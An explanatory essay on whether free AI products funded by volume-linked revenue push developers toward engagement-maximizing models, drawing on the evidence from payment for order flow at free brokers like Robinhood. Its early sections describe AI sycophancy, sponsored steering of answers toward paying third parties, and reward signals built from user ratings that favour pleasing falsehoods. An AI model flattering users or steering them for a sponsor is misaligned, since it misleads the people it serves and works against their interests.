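# Free AI products and the incentive to build models that maximize engagement

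## Who pays for a free product, and the argument about what follows

A zero-price product is one that a firm supplies without charging its users money. Radio stations and free newspapers worked this way long before the internet, and advertisers paid for them. Search engines, social networks, stock-trading apps and AI chatbots are now offered free too, though their funding comes from different sources. The worry about free AI is that a developer whose income grows with use has a reason to build models that flatter people, keep them talking or push them toward a sponsor's goods. Critics earlier raised much the same worry about commission-free stock-trading apps, where researchers have been able to measure much more of the suspected effect.

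### Where the money comes from

Even a digital product costs money to provide, so a firm that charges nothing normally wants something else in return. The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), a background note for competition officials by James Mancini and Cristina Volpin, identifies the usual aims as users' data, their attention to advertisements, or a base of customers who will later pay for an upgrade or a related product. It sets aside open-source software, which people sometimes give away on principle. To cover stock trading and AI, the list also needs to include brokers' sale of customers' orders and AI companies' use of investors' cash.

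Selling orders is the least familiar of these. When a customer of a free trading app taps "buy", the broker can send the order to a trading firm, which carries it out and pays the broker for sending it. This is called payment for order flow, or PFOF. Because the broker is paid for each order, it earns more when customers trade more.

A firm that sells advertising earns money from attention rather than orders, since each further page, video or message is another spot for an ad. A shopping site that takes a cut of the sale price, as *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out, profits more when the shopper picks a more expensive version of the same product. Its cut doesn't depend on how long the shopper stays. The incentive from data is less clear. A firm can sell data, aim ads with it or improve the product with it, and more use yields more of it, but the firm presumably learns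 less from a person's thousandth message than from their tenth.

A free plan can also serve as a sample of a paid one. The developer wants people to like the product enough to pay, but every free message uses computing time, and a free plan that does everything gives users little reason to pay. For a service with both ads and subscriptions, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats the amount of advertising, the usage cap and the subscription price as a joint decision.

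A company with a profitable search engine or office suite can give away a chatbot to protect or promote what it already sells. Its income then depends only loosely on how much people use the chatbot. Funding from investors depends on usage even less directly. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (January 2026), the information-systems researcher Raffaele Ciriello reported that OpenAI expected to burn US$115 billion over five years. Venture funding mostly postpones the question of who pays, because investors are buying a share of later income. But a large, active user base is one of the things that makes that income believable.

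The argument about incentives depends on volume-linked revenue, meaning income that rises with each extra trade, message or minute of use, no matter who pays. A free chatbot funded by a search engine's profits largely lacks this kind of revenue. Paid products can have it, as when an old-fashioned broker charged a commission on every trade and so earned more when clients traded more. Unlike users of a free product, though, the broker's clients felt each charge, which gave them a reason to trade less.

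Economists disagree about whether the users of a free product are paying for it. Mancini and Volpin describe both positions. Some economists hold that people don't give anything up just because a firm earns money from their data or attention. Others answer that data and attention are the price, and point to evidence that cheaper mobile apps collect more data than paid ones. Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, criticize the popular inference that because there is no free lunch, consumers must be covering the bill in some hidden way. They have a point, since an advertiser may be covering it. But the argument about incentives holds either way, because a third party's payments can change what a firm builds even if the user gives up nothing. The change would then show up in the product's quality, which is the focus of the third approach in the OECD note, because quality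 is what can still change when the price is zero.

### Four behaviors and their neighbors

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as sessions, messages, minutes, return visits or trades. It doesn't measure whether people were better off for using the product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the difference with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of chips. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The guest might have welcomed a refill of salad. In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever item is in front of it, and a considered self, whose judgment they take to be what the user really wants.

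Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose each item the considered self wants is worth 1.5 units to it, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1. It wants ten items per visit on average, for a net gain of 5 units. After that, each item still has some chance of drawing the impulsive self on to another, and each surplus item wastes 1 unit. If the chance is 50 percent, the user sees one surplus item on average, so the visit runs to 11 items and the net gain falls to 4. At 80 percent, there are four surplus items, so the visit runs to 14 and the gain falls to 1. At 90 percent, there are nine surplus items and the visit becomes a net loss of 4, so a user who foresees this deletes the app. Until then, the platform's usage figures only rise. Visits would also lengthen if the considered self wanted more items, which would be good for the user, so the platform cannot distinguish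 the two cases from session length alone.

Return visits are also a form of engagement, but they are harder to judge than time spent. OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, but that it does watch whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this some support, because in it the considered self decides whether to open the app, which makes a return better evidence of benefit than a long session. But real people also open apps out of habit, and a count of return visits treats somebody who comes back each night and regrets it the same as somebody who comes back each morning with a work question.

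Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Several dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also include the flatterer's motive of gaining some advantage. It is better to leave out that motive when describing a model, because whether anyone gains from the flattery still has to be established.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from courtesy by three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description; the answer shifts toward the cue; and the shift reduces truthfulness, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth and agreement alone do not count as sycophancy.

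An upset user might write that they were right to stop speaking to their brother. It is courteous to call the quarrel painful and ask what happened, but sycophantic to declare the user right after hearing only one side. An answer that sympathizes without saying who was right is harder to classify. Li and colleagues allow that omitting a correction can be a shift toward the user, so the classification depends on whether this person needed to hear a doubt just then. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts, from social sycophancy, where only its manner is too accommodating. Whether the social kind is wrong depends on context. Any rate of sycophancy therefore depends on how someone chose to classify cases like this one. The developer Anthropic, in criteria quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), looks at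 whether its Claude models push back, hold a position when challenged, praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. A kind reply could fail the last of these without misleading anyone.

Compulsive use is use that continues against the user's own considered wishes or despite harm, so heavy use alone does not qualify. In *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) describe a World Health Organization diagnosis that requires impaired control, priority for gaming over other activities and continued play despite bad consequences. Clinicians should not base the diagnosis on frequent play alone. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) apply the same idea to chatbots in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They followed up 114 adults after a year and found that people's motives for using AI predicted problematic use. Turning to AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this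 link than frequency of use did. The finding is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and came from an earlier experiment on emotional uses of AI, but it gives a reason to distrust hours of use as a measure of compulsive use.

A person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and is glad of it is a heavy user, but the use is not compulsive if they can stop when they mean to, still sleep and see friends, and would choose the same again after thinking it over. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, applies much the same test to reliance, which it accepts where the person would endorse it on reflection. Being glad doesn't quite settle the matter, because the person may enjoy the conversation and regret it at two in the morning, or enjoy it throughout while losing a job over it. A log of messages would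 not distinguish either case from use that isn't compulsive.

Sponsored steering happens when a model's answer moves the user toward a paying third party's product or aim. A labeled ad in a box beside the answer is not steering. Steering can be hard to tell from relevant advice, as when a travel assistant recommends a hotel that pays a high commission and also suits the traveler best. The useful question is whether the assistant would have given the same answer if nobody had paid. If so, the commission is a conflict of interest that didn't change the answer in this case. Ordinary product testing won't reveal the difference. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions to two groups of users and compares the results. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, observes that a message pushing a worse hotel with a higher commission produces the same signal as one that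 surfaces a better match, because both are recorded as a booking.

### How ratings become a reward signal

A developer first trains a chat model on a large amount of text, then tunes it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. One signal can come from users' ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, and training on it favors the kinds of answers users rate highly. If users give a pleasing falsehood as many thumbs-up as the truth, this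 signal doesn't favor the truth, so other signals have to.

Usage can also influence which model a company releases, even if it isn't part of the training reward. Before a release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company that picks the candidate people used most is selecting for engagement.

### The argument in four premises

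The case against free products with volume-linked revenue runs as follows.

1. Someone pays the developer more when users do more of something.
2. The developer can raise that quantity by changing the product or the model.
3. It will, because competition, reputation and law are too weak to stop it.
4. What raises the quantity leaves users worse off by their own standards.

If all four hold, the funding will tend to produce products that harm their users. The first three alone lead only to products that people use more, which is also true of most good products.

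Vicki Bogan, an economist at Cornell University, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Game Stopped?* (Bogan, 2021) that brokers funded by payment for order flow (PFOF) earn more when their customers trade more. These brokers therefore fill their apps with prompts, notifications and rewards that encourage trading, though frequent trading does most households no good. Ciriello argues similarly that advertising rewards chatbots for engagement, and that what holds attention best is often misleading or emotionally charged. Bogan also told the committee that dropping commissions removed a barrier to owning stocks, which is one of the main ways American households build wealth. The same funding may thus help people into the market and then encourage them to trade too much.

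The first premise can mostly be checked by reading financial accounts, and it will be true of some AI products and false of others. The second is easier to grant. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that developers control an assistant's behavior, memory and engagement settings, while users cannot inspect the training data or the tests and so cannot check whose interests the system serves. Lange also argues that a developer can breach its duty of loyalty to users even if no user has been harmed, and sees a possible conflict wherever engagement or retention figures shape the system. That seems right as a claim about duty, but it does not establish the fourth premise, that harm occurs.

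Much of the disagreement is over the third premise. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, give a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem by letting users leave a service that treats them badly. In their model, some users think digital ads are more informative than they are. These users buy too much, which raises prices for everyone else, so both groups do worse under advertising than under subscription. In the 2024 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues report that this result holds even with competition, because digital ads weaken the rivalry between firms and between platforms. The harm in this model comes from what people buy, so it supports the worry about steering better than the worry about long sessions.

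*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a commercial reason for restraint. It models an AI search service that decides for each query whether to insert an ad. The most profitable policy is to show the ad only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which keeps users around and turns some of them into subscribers. The more a subscription is worth relative to an ad, the more often the service omits the ad. Even a developer interested only in profit would then limit ads, at least while subscriptions bring in good money. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also states an intention to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Ciriello expects voluntary limits like this to weaken once advertising becomes central to the business, as he thinks they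 did at social media companies. His forecast extrapolates from one industry to another, and OpenAI's promise is so far evidence only of its intentions.

Kleinberg and colleagues challenge the fourth premise by showing that more engagement can go with more or less benefit, depending on what the platform changed to get it. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it still offers too much content that they consume on impulse, because it assumes that their behavior reveals their preferences. A developer with no advertisers could make the same mistake by training on thumbs-up clicks. Evidence that a free chatbot flatters people or keeps them using it would therefore not show that its funding was responsible without a comparison to products that earn money differently.

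Brokerage is the best place to test this because so much of it is on record. US brokers disclose what trading firms pay them for orders. The time and price of every trade are recorded, so researchers can see whether customers traded more after an app changed. Losses are measured in dollars, and there is little doubt about the customers' own standard, since nearly all of them hope to make money and their results can be compared with buying and holding. The harm from a flattering AI answer can't be measured that way, and the developer keeps the logs. The brokerage record is also incomplete. Customers still pay for a free trade through the spread, the gap between the buying and the selling price, and Bogan notes that they cannot see exactly how much.

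The comparison is also loose because an extra trade costs a broker next to nothing to process, while a developer has to pay for the computing time that an extra message uses. So the developer gains from an extra message only if it brings in more than it costs. That condition is getting easier to meet. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen sharply.

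## What free stock trading cost its customers

A customer who pays no commission still pays the spread between the buying and selling prices. Suppose the best public offer to sell a stock is $50.03 and the best public bid is $49.97. The spread is 6 cents, and the midpoint of $50.00 is a fair estimate of the share's current value. Someone who buys at the offer pays 3 cents more than the midpoint and loses another 3 cents when selling at the bid. The broker has a lot of influence over this cost.

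### From the app to the wholesaler

Most US retail brokers send their customers' orders to wholesalers, the trading firms that pay for order flow (PFOF), rather than to a stock exchange. When a customer buys a share, a wholesaler such as Citadel Securities or Virtu usually sells it to them directly and hopes to buy one back for less. If it sells at $50.03 and buys a replacement at around the $50.00 midpoint, it makes about 3 cents. Wholesalers prefer orders from ordinary investors, who seldom know anything that is about to move the price. When a hedge fund buys, the price may jump minutes later and leave the seller with a loss.

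Retail orders are therefore worth money to the wholesaler, which can give up part of its 3 cents a share to attract more of them. It can sell the share below the public offer, say at $50.01, which saves the customer 2 cents. Traders call this saving "price improvement". The wholesaler can also pay the broker, which is PFOF. If it needs 1 cent a share for its costs and profit, it has 2 cents to divide between the customer and the broker, and paying the broker more leaves less for the customer.

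The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, lets them take these payments if they disclose them in quarterly reports and meet a duty called best execution. This duty requires a broker to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), which settled its case against the best-known free broker, bases the duty partly on the loyalty an agent owes a client. A broker need not examine every order individually, but it must regularly and rigorously review the prices its customers get. The duty doesn't specify how much of the wholesaler's 2 cents the customer should receive.

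### Robinhood's bargain with the wholesalers

Robinhood opened to the public in 2015 with commission-free trading as its main selling point. At first, another broker passed Robinhood's orders to wholesalers and shared the wholesalers' payments with Robinhood. In May 2016 Robinhood began negotiating with the wholesalers directly, and some of them told it that higher payments would leave less money for price improvement. At least one said that large brokers typically had an 80/20 split, with 80% going to customers as price improvement and 20% to the broker as payment for order flow.

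According to the SEC, Robinhood got roughly the reverse, a 20/80 split. It had explicitly offered to accept less price improvement than the wholesalers proposed in return for a higher payment to itself. When one wholesaler said in mid-2017 that it would now pay Robinhood only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

With the invented 2 cents a share from above, an 80/20 split gives the customer 1.6 cents and the broker 0.4 cents. A 20/80 split gives the customer 0.4 cents, which is 1.2 cents worse. Competing brokers then charged a commission of about $5 an order, so the free broker was still cheaper for small orders. Someone buying 50 shares lost 60 cents on the price but came out $4.40 ahead. At about 417 shares, the loss on the price equaled the $5 saved on commission, and someone buying 1,000 shares ended up $7 behind.

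Robinhood itself found a lower break-even point. In an internal analysis in March 2019, its staff concluded that for most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would be better off using another broker, even after paying the commission. Compared with competitors, the average Robinhood order lost over $15 in price improvement if it was for more than 500 shares, and over $23 if it was for more than 2,000.

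The SEC calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019 customers lost $34.1 million in this way, after subtracting the commissions they had saved. The SEC's announcement of the case (2020) called this the aggregate loss to customers, but its order against Robinhood attributes the sum to "certain Robinhood orders", which suggests that it leaves out the orders on which customers came out ahead. There were probably many more of those, because Robinhood's *Demystifying payment for order flow* (2021) puts the vast majority of its orders at under 100 shares. The $34.1 million is best read as the loss to people who placed large orders. Free trading may well have saved Robinhood's customers money as a group, assuming they would have made the same number of trades if they had paid commissions.

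Customers had little chance of working this out, because Robinhood kept PFOF off the web page where it explained its income. In 2014, before the launch, the page said Robinhood expected to receive PFOF. After a best-selling book and news stories made the practice controversial, Robinhood removed the reference that December. It put up a separate page, where it called the payments "indirect" and "negligible" and promised to update the main page if that changed. From 2015 to mid-2016, PFOF made up more than 80 percent of the company's revenue. Sometime in 2016, Robinhood deleted the separate page.

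The main page, "How Robinhood Makes Money", stayed up. In 2016 and 2017 the company added two smaller sources of income to it, subscriptions and interest from lending securities, but it did not add PFOF until October 2018. Training documents told customer service staff to "avoid" the subject and called PFOF an "incorrect" answer to the question of how Robinhood made money. A determined customer could have found the payments in the quarterly reports that the SEC requires, and customer agreements said that Robinhood "may" receive them. But when about 150 people asked the company directly, its representatives didn't tell them.

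When Robinhood finally listed payment for order flow (PFOF), after questions in the press, it also claimed that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. That month, its employees first compared its execution quality with competitors' and found that Robinhood was worse on most measures. The claim stayed on the website until June 2019.

Robinhood's required reviews of best execution had not caught the problem. The company set up a Best Execution Committee in 2016, which met at least monthly and could see that customers were getting little price improvement. But the committee did not compare its figures with those of other brokers until October 2018. In 2017 Robinhood also built software that sent each order to whichever wholesaler had given the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. This made the wholesalers compete, but only over what remained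 after each had paid Robinhood's high rate, so the software couldn't measure what customers would have received at a lower rate.

Robinhood settled, agreeing to pay a $65 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its practices. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. But several of the most damaging findings come from the company's own analysis.

The case supports the claim that reputation and law can be too weak to restrain a firm, at least for a few years. But the harm was a worse price on each trade, and the SEC did not find here that payment for order flow had led anyone to trade more.

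### Prices at six accounts

In a later experiment, *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) compared six accounts at five brokers by placing 85,000 orders. From December 2021 to June 2022, they bought the same amount of the same stock at the same time through different accounts, then sold it about half an hour later. Most orders were for around $100, and the stocks varied in price and volatility. The researchers used their own money to avoid any conflict of interest. They lost about $23,000, according to *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (Miller, 2022).

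The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 percent at TD Ameritrade to 0.46 percent at Interactive Brokers' Pro account, before any commission. On a $1,000 investment, that is 70 cents to $4.60. Few people would notice the difference, but Miller cites the researchers' estimate that each hundredth of a percentage point is worth $2.8 billion a year to US retail traders together. The figures below come from slides that Schwarz and colleagues presented in 2024.

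| Account | PFOF (cents per share) | Price improvement (cents per share) | Price improvement (% of spread) | Round-trip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.099 | 7.84 | 47.2 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.180 | 5.60 | 36.1 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 6.54 | 35.8 | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.215 | 4.44 | 26.8 | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | amount not available | 3.56 | 19.5 | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0 | 2.78 | 18.8 | 0.46% |

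Payment for order flow (PFOF) doesn't seem to explain the differences, because the accounts with the highest payments didn't have the worst prices. The Pro account had the worst prices even though it took no PFOF and charged a commission. TD Ameritrade took PFOF and had the best prices, and Fidelity, which took none, did about as well as E*Trade, which did. The payments also look too small to matter much. Robinhood's customers got 3.4 cents a share less price improvement than TD Ameritrade's, and Robinhood's average payment was about a fifth of one cent.

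Wholesalers gave one broker's customers better prices than another's for identical orders. The price gap between TD Ameritrade and Robinhood was 22.5 percent of the spread. It was the same size when the researchers looked only at trades that both brokers had sent to the same wholesaler, so the brokers' choice of wholesalers doesn't explain it.

Schwarz and colleagues think the brokers' prices most likely differ because their customers do. A wholesaler does badly when it trades against well-informed people, who may include some clients of Interactive Brokers, or when many people buy the same stock at once, as Robinhood's customers may do. The researchers couldn't see each broker's full stream of orders, so they used data on all off-exchange trades in the minute around each of their own. Price improvement when buyers most outnumbered sellers differed from price improvement when sellers most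 outnumbered buyers by 31 to 36 percent of the spread, which is about as large as the gap between the best and worst accounts. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the brokers' customers actually differ in this way. If it is right, an app that draws its users into the same few stocks would worsen their prices even if the broker took no payment for order flow.

The comparison of sizes, however, is less decisive than it looks in the table. By 2021 Robinhood's payment was a fixed percentage of the spread, and Robinhood Securities' *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) gives the rate as 12.35 percent during regular trading hours in October 2025. At that rate, Robinhood would have earned about 2 cents a share on a stock with the experiment's average spread of 17 cents. That is more than half of the 3.4-cent gap with TD Ameritrade and nearly ten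 times the average payment in the table. The table's average comes from disclosures covering all Robinhood customers' orders and presumably reflects cheaper stocks with narrower spreads. The rate may have been different in 2022, but PFOF could account for part of Robinhood's own poor results. It cannot explain the ranking of the brokers, or why the Pro account did so badly without PFOF.

Other evidence on stocks doesn't settle the matter. *How Does Payment for Order Flow Influence Markets?* (Boulton, Shohfi and Walz, 2025) cites a 2022 randomized trial by Levy as showing that brokers with more PFOF revenue got their customers less price improvement. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) lists the same trial among several studies that largely found no link between PFOF and price improvement. The trial covered about 1,000 trades at three brokers, which is too few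 brokers to provide much evidence about a correlation across them.

Huang and colleagues extended the trading experiment to 150,000 orders, and the results give reason to doubt that best execution does much to protect small customers. Every wholesaler paid a given broker the same PFOF, so the broker had no financial reason to prefer an expensive one. Yet the cost of trading differed widely and persistently between wholesalers. About two-thirds of the brokers hardly changed where they sent orders in response, and even sent more of them to the wholesalers with worse prices. If every broker had used the wholesaler that was cheapest the month before, the cost of trading relative to the spread would have fallen by 34 percent on average. Robinhood was the most responsive broker in the sample. The orders were small, and brokers may take more care over large ones. Still, brokers don't bear the cost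 of a bad price, and that seems to be enough to make some of them inattentive even when they gain no extra PFOF from using an expensive wholesaler.

### Why the two findings differ

The SEC settled its case in December 2020, but the conduct it covered ended in June 2019, and the experiment began in December 2021. Between that conduct and the experiment, the way wholesalers paid Robinhood changed. *A Letter From Robinhood Co-Founder & Co-CEO Vlad Tenev* (2018) gave the earlier rate as about $0.00026 per dollar traded, or 2.6 cents on a $100 share. That could exceed the wholesaler's whole margin on an actively traded stock. If a $100 share has a 4-cent spread, the wholesaler makes at most 2 cents against the midpoint. Paying Robinhood 2.6 cents puts it at a loss on that order even if it gives the customer nothing, and it has to recover the money from other orders. A payment of 12.35 percent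 of the spread would be about half a cent on the same share, leaving 1.5 cents for the customer and the wholesaler.

It is harder to say how far Robinhood's average payment fell. Robinhood reported earning 0.23 cents a share in the last quarter of 2020. At the 2018 rate, it would have earned that on a share costing about $9, so the average fell only if its customers' typical share cost more than that. The change in the formula matters more than the average, because a payment tied to the spread cannot use up the whole margin on the stocks with the thinnest margins.

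The experiment found that Robinhood customers received price improvement of 26.8 percent of the spread in 2022. Robinhood was taking 12.35 percent in 2025. Together, these figures suggest that customers received a little under 70 percent of the combined amount, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different years. That share is far better than 20 percent but still below the 80 percent that one wholesaler had described as typical.

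Even in the earlier period, PFOF was probably not the only cause of Robinhood's inferior prices. Robinhood's staff found an average loss of $15 on orders of more than 500 shares. At the 2018 rate, an order would have to be worth about $58,000 for the payment to reach that amount. Some orders were surely that large, but it is hard to believe that the average one was. The SEC said the high payments caused the inferior prices "in large part", which leaves room for other causes. Customers crowding into the same stocks may have been one.

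The two studies also differed in order size. The losses the SEC found came from large orders, while the experiment used mostly small ones, though orders of up to $5,000 gave similar results. By 2022 the major brokers had all dropped their commissions, so a customer who got a worse price at Robinhood was no longer saving $5 in commission by trading there.

The evidence on stocks suggests that payment for order flow (PFOF) can worsen customers' prices when a broker bargains hard for it and nobody compares the broker's prices with other brokers' prices. At the rates brokers have charged since, PFOF explains little of the difference in prices between brokers. Robinhood acknowledges in its routing report that SEC staff have observed a potential trade-off between PFOF and price improvement, but says it believes the payments it receives do not interfere with best execution.

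### Options and crypto pay the broker more

PFOF matters more for options than for stocks. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price until a set date. It costs much less than the stock, and can multiply in value or expire worthless. Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow and Asset Choice*, estimated from brokers' disclosures that a broker typically earned 40 cents in PFOF for an options trade covering 100 shares, and 20 cents for a trade of 100 shares of stock.

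That difference is larger for equal sums of money. The average retail stock trade was in a $25 stock, so $1,000 bought 40 shares and earned the broker 8 cents. The average option cost $5 a share, so $1,000 bought options on 200 shares and earned the broker 80 cents, ten times as much. When brokers also charged a $5 commission, the gap hardly mattered to them, because a trade of options on 100 shares brought in $5.40 and a trade of 100 shares of stock brought in $5.20. After they dropped the commission, the difference in what they earned from one trade or another came mainly from PFOF.

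Wholesalers make more on options orders than on stock orders, so they can pay more for them. Spreads on options are much wider, partly because some exchanges let options prices move only in steps of 5 or 10 cents, while stock prices move in single cents. Options must trade on an exchange, but exchanges compete for wholesalers' business by adopting rules that favor wholesalers. A wholesaler that brings in a customer's order proposes a price, and other firms can then try to beat it in a short auction. The wholesaler may pay a lower fee than its rivals or have the right to match any better price, so rivals have less reason to take part.

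Ernst and Spatt found clear evidence that options customers get worse prices when trading firms pay brokers for their orders, a practice called payment for order flow (PFOF). Each options exchange assigns a lead trading firm to each stock's options, and the assignments differ between exchanges. Citadel, for example, had Walgreens options on a Chicago exchange and Coca-Cola options on a Miami one, while another firm had Coca-Cola in Chicago and Walgreens in Miami. By comparing the same options on different exchanges, the researchers could separate the effect of the firm from that of the stock or the exchange. On an option priced at $2, customers got a price 2 cents a share worse when the lead firm paid PFOF, about five times the 0.4 cents their broker received. In stocks, by contrast, they found that wholesalers gave retail customers better prices than the exchanges did, and that customers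 saved more than their brokers received in PFOF.

Crypto orders earn brokers even more per dollar traded. A working paper by Boulton and colleagues, from the SEC's economics division but not representing the agency's views, put Robinhood's payment at 0.35 percent of the sum traded, or $3.50 on a $1,000 order. Ernst and Spatt's figures work out to 0.08 percent for options and 0.008 percent for stocks.

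Boulton and colleagues suggest that crypto wholesalers pay so much because the customers are even less well informed than those who trade options. This remains a hypothesis, because they infer it largely from the size of the payment. Another reason may be that the quarterly disclosures required for stocks and options do not cover crypto, which makes it harder for customers to compare prices. The paper also estimates that after Robinhood introduced new crypto assets, wider spreads cost traders on other platforms about $4.8 million a day. That figure deserves more caution, because it rests on comparing each asset before and after its introduction, and 12 of the 19 assets were introduced between April and October 2022, when crypto prices were collapsing.

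These rates reward a broker for steering customers toward options and crypto, as well as for getting them to trade more. A customer who puts $1,000 into options instead of stocks is worth ten times as much to the broker, and one who puts it into crypto is worth more than 40 times as much. Best execution offers little protection here, since it concerns the price of an order and not whether the customer should have placed it. Customers also stand to lose more. Ernst and Spatt built sample portfolios from options that retail customers had traded, and half of the portfolios lost more than 90 percent of their value when held to expiration.

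A broker does not obviously wrong people by offering them options. Ernst and Spatt note that some customers want risk, and that some might otherwise not invest at all. Tenev made a similar argument to Congress in 2021, saying that the right comparison for Robinhood's customers was with not investing, rather than with holding the whole market. That may be true of people who came to the app for options, but it is less convincing for someone who came to buy shares and moved to options after the app suggested it.

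Much of Robinhood's income now comes from these other products. In 2021, according to Boulton and colleagues, customers' trades brought in $1.4 billion, of which options made up 49 percent, crypto 30 percent and stocks 21 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest for which figures are available, trades brought in $867 million, or 61 percent of the total net revenue of $1.424 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). Options accounted for $399 million, stocks for $121 million and crypto for $120 million. Event contracts, which pay out if something specified happens, such as a candidate winning an election, brought in another $173 million, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

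Not all of this is PFOF, since the crypto figure includes Bitstamp, an exchange that Robinhood owns, but nearly all of it depends on trading volume. Stock trading, which Robinhood became known for offering free, now brings in less than a tenth of the company's revenue, and options bring in more than three times as much.

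## Whether free trading and game-like apps make people trade more

For each dollar in the average account, Robinhood's customers traded nine times as many shares as E*Trade's customers and 40 times as many as Charles Schwab's in the first quarter of 2020. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites these figures from *The New York Times*.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Counting shares makes people who buy cheap stocks look more active, and dividing by account size does the same for people with little money. The paper also reports that in mid-2020 Robinhood had about 13 million users, who made 4.3 million trades a day. Schwab's 12.7 million customers made 1.8 million, and E\*Trade's 5.5 million made 1.1 million. Robinhood therefore had about 2.3 times as many trades per customer as Schwab and 1.7 times as many as E\*Trade. These ratios are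 approximate because brokers have some discretion in how they count trades.

By then none of the three charged a commission on stock trades. Free trading may have made all their customers trade more than before, but it can't explain why Robinhood's customers traded more than the other two firms'. The app's features may have prompted trades, the app may have attracted people who would trade often anywhere, or Robinhood may have sold more of the products that people trade often, such as options and crypto.

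The argument about incentives depends on why Robinhood's users traded more. If features cause the extra trading, a broker that earns money on each trade can raise its income by redesigning its app. If Robinhood merely attracted eager traders, they would have traded about as much elsewhere, and a redesign would change little.

### Removing the fee

eToro, an online broker with customers in many countries, ran something close to an experiment on price in 2019. It stopped charging its 0.8 percent fee on ordinary stock trades in certain countries, while customers elsewhere kept paying. Fees on leveraged trades, which customers make partly with borrowed money, stayed the same everywhere.

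Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) used the records of more than 160,000 eToro users to compare trading before and after the change, in countries with and without the fee, and in ordinary and leveraged trades. These comparisons let them separate the effect of the fee from that of other events, since exciting stock market news would have raised trading in every country and a local craze would have raised leveraged trading too.

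Without the fee, users made over 30 percent more trades a month and spread their money more widely. Their returns before fees did not change, so the extra trades were apparently no worse than the others, and their returns after fees improved significantly. Someone making ten $100 trades a month would have paid $8 in fees before the change, and would typically have made 13 trades with no fee after it.

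Even-Tov and colleagues described these results in a letter to the SEC because brokers had warned that one of its proposed rules might bring commissions back. The researchers argued that commissions would discourage people from investing and diversifying. The effect on diversification could be larger for a flat commission, like the roughly $5 per trade that US brokers used to charge, than for eToro's percentage fee. Dividing $1,000 among ten stocks would have cost $50, compared with $5 for putting it all into one.

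In April 2017, Taiwan's government halved its tax on day trades (buying and selling the same stock within a day) from 0.3 to 0.15 percent. According to Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026), the economists Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin studied about 14,000 accounts whose owners had day-traded in the previous year. Day trading in these accounts rose by 30 percent. The tax saving alone should have raised the average portfolio's return by more than 1 percentage point, but the return fell by 0.8 points.

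The main reason was that the least skilled investors responded most. Those with the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their day trading by 45 percent, compared with 22 percent for those with the largest. Lower trading costs can leave such investors worse off. For example, a hypothetical investor who loses 30 cents per $100 traded and trades $10,000 loses $30. If cheaper trading cuts the loss to 25 cents per $100 but the investor trades 45 percent more, the total loss rises to about $36. Chen and Lin estimate that the less sophisticated investors' annual losses rose from about 6 percent of their portfolios to about 9 percent.

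The trades also got worse. Investors placed more orders at round-number prices, neglected more of their open orders and moved toward stocks in the news. On average they kept only 0.10 percentage points of the 0.15-point tax cut. In the dissertation *Essays in Financial Economics* (2026), Chen takes this as evidence that trading costs make investors more disciplined. Chen also reports that large investors gained from the reform and that prices became less volatile within the day.

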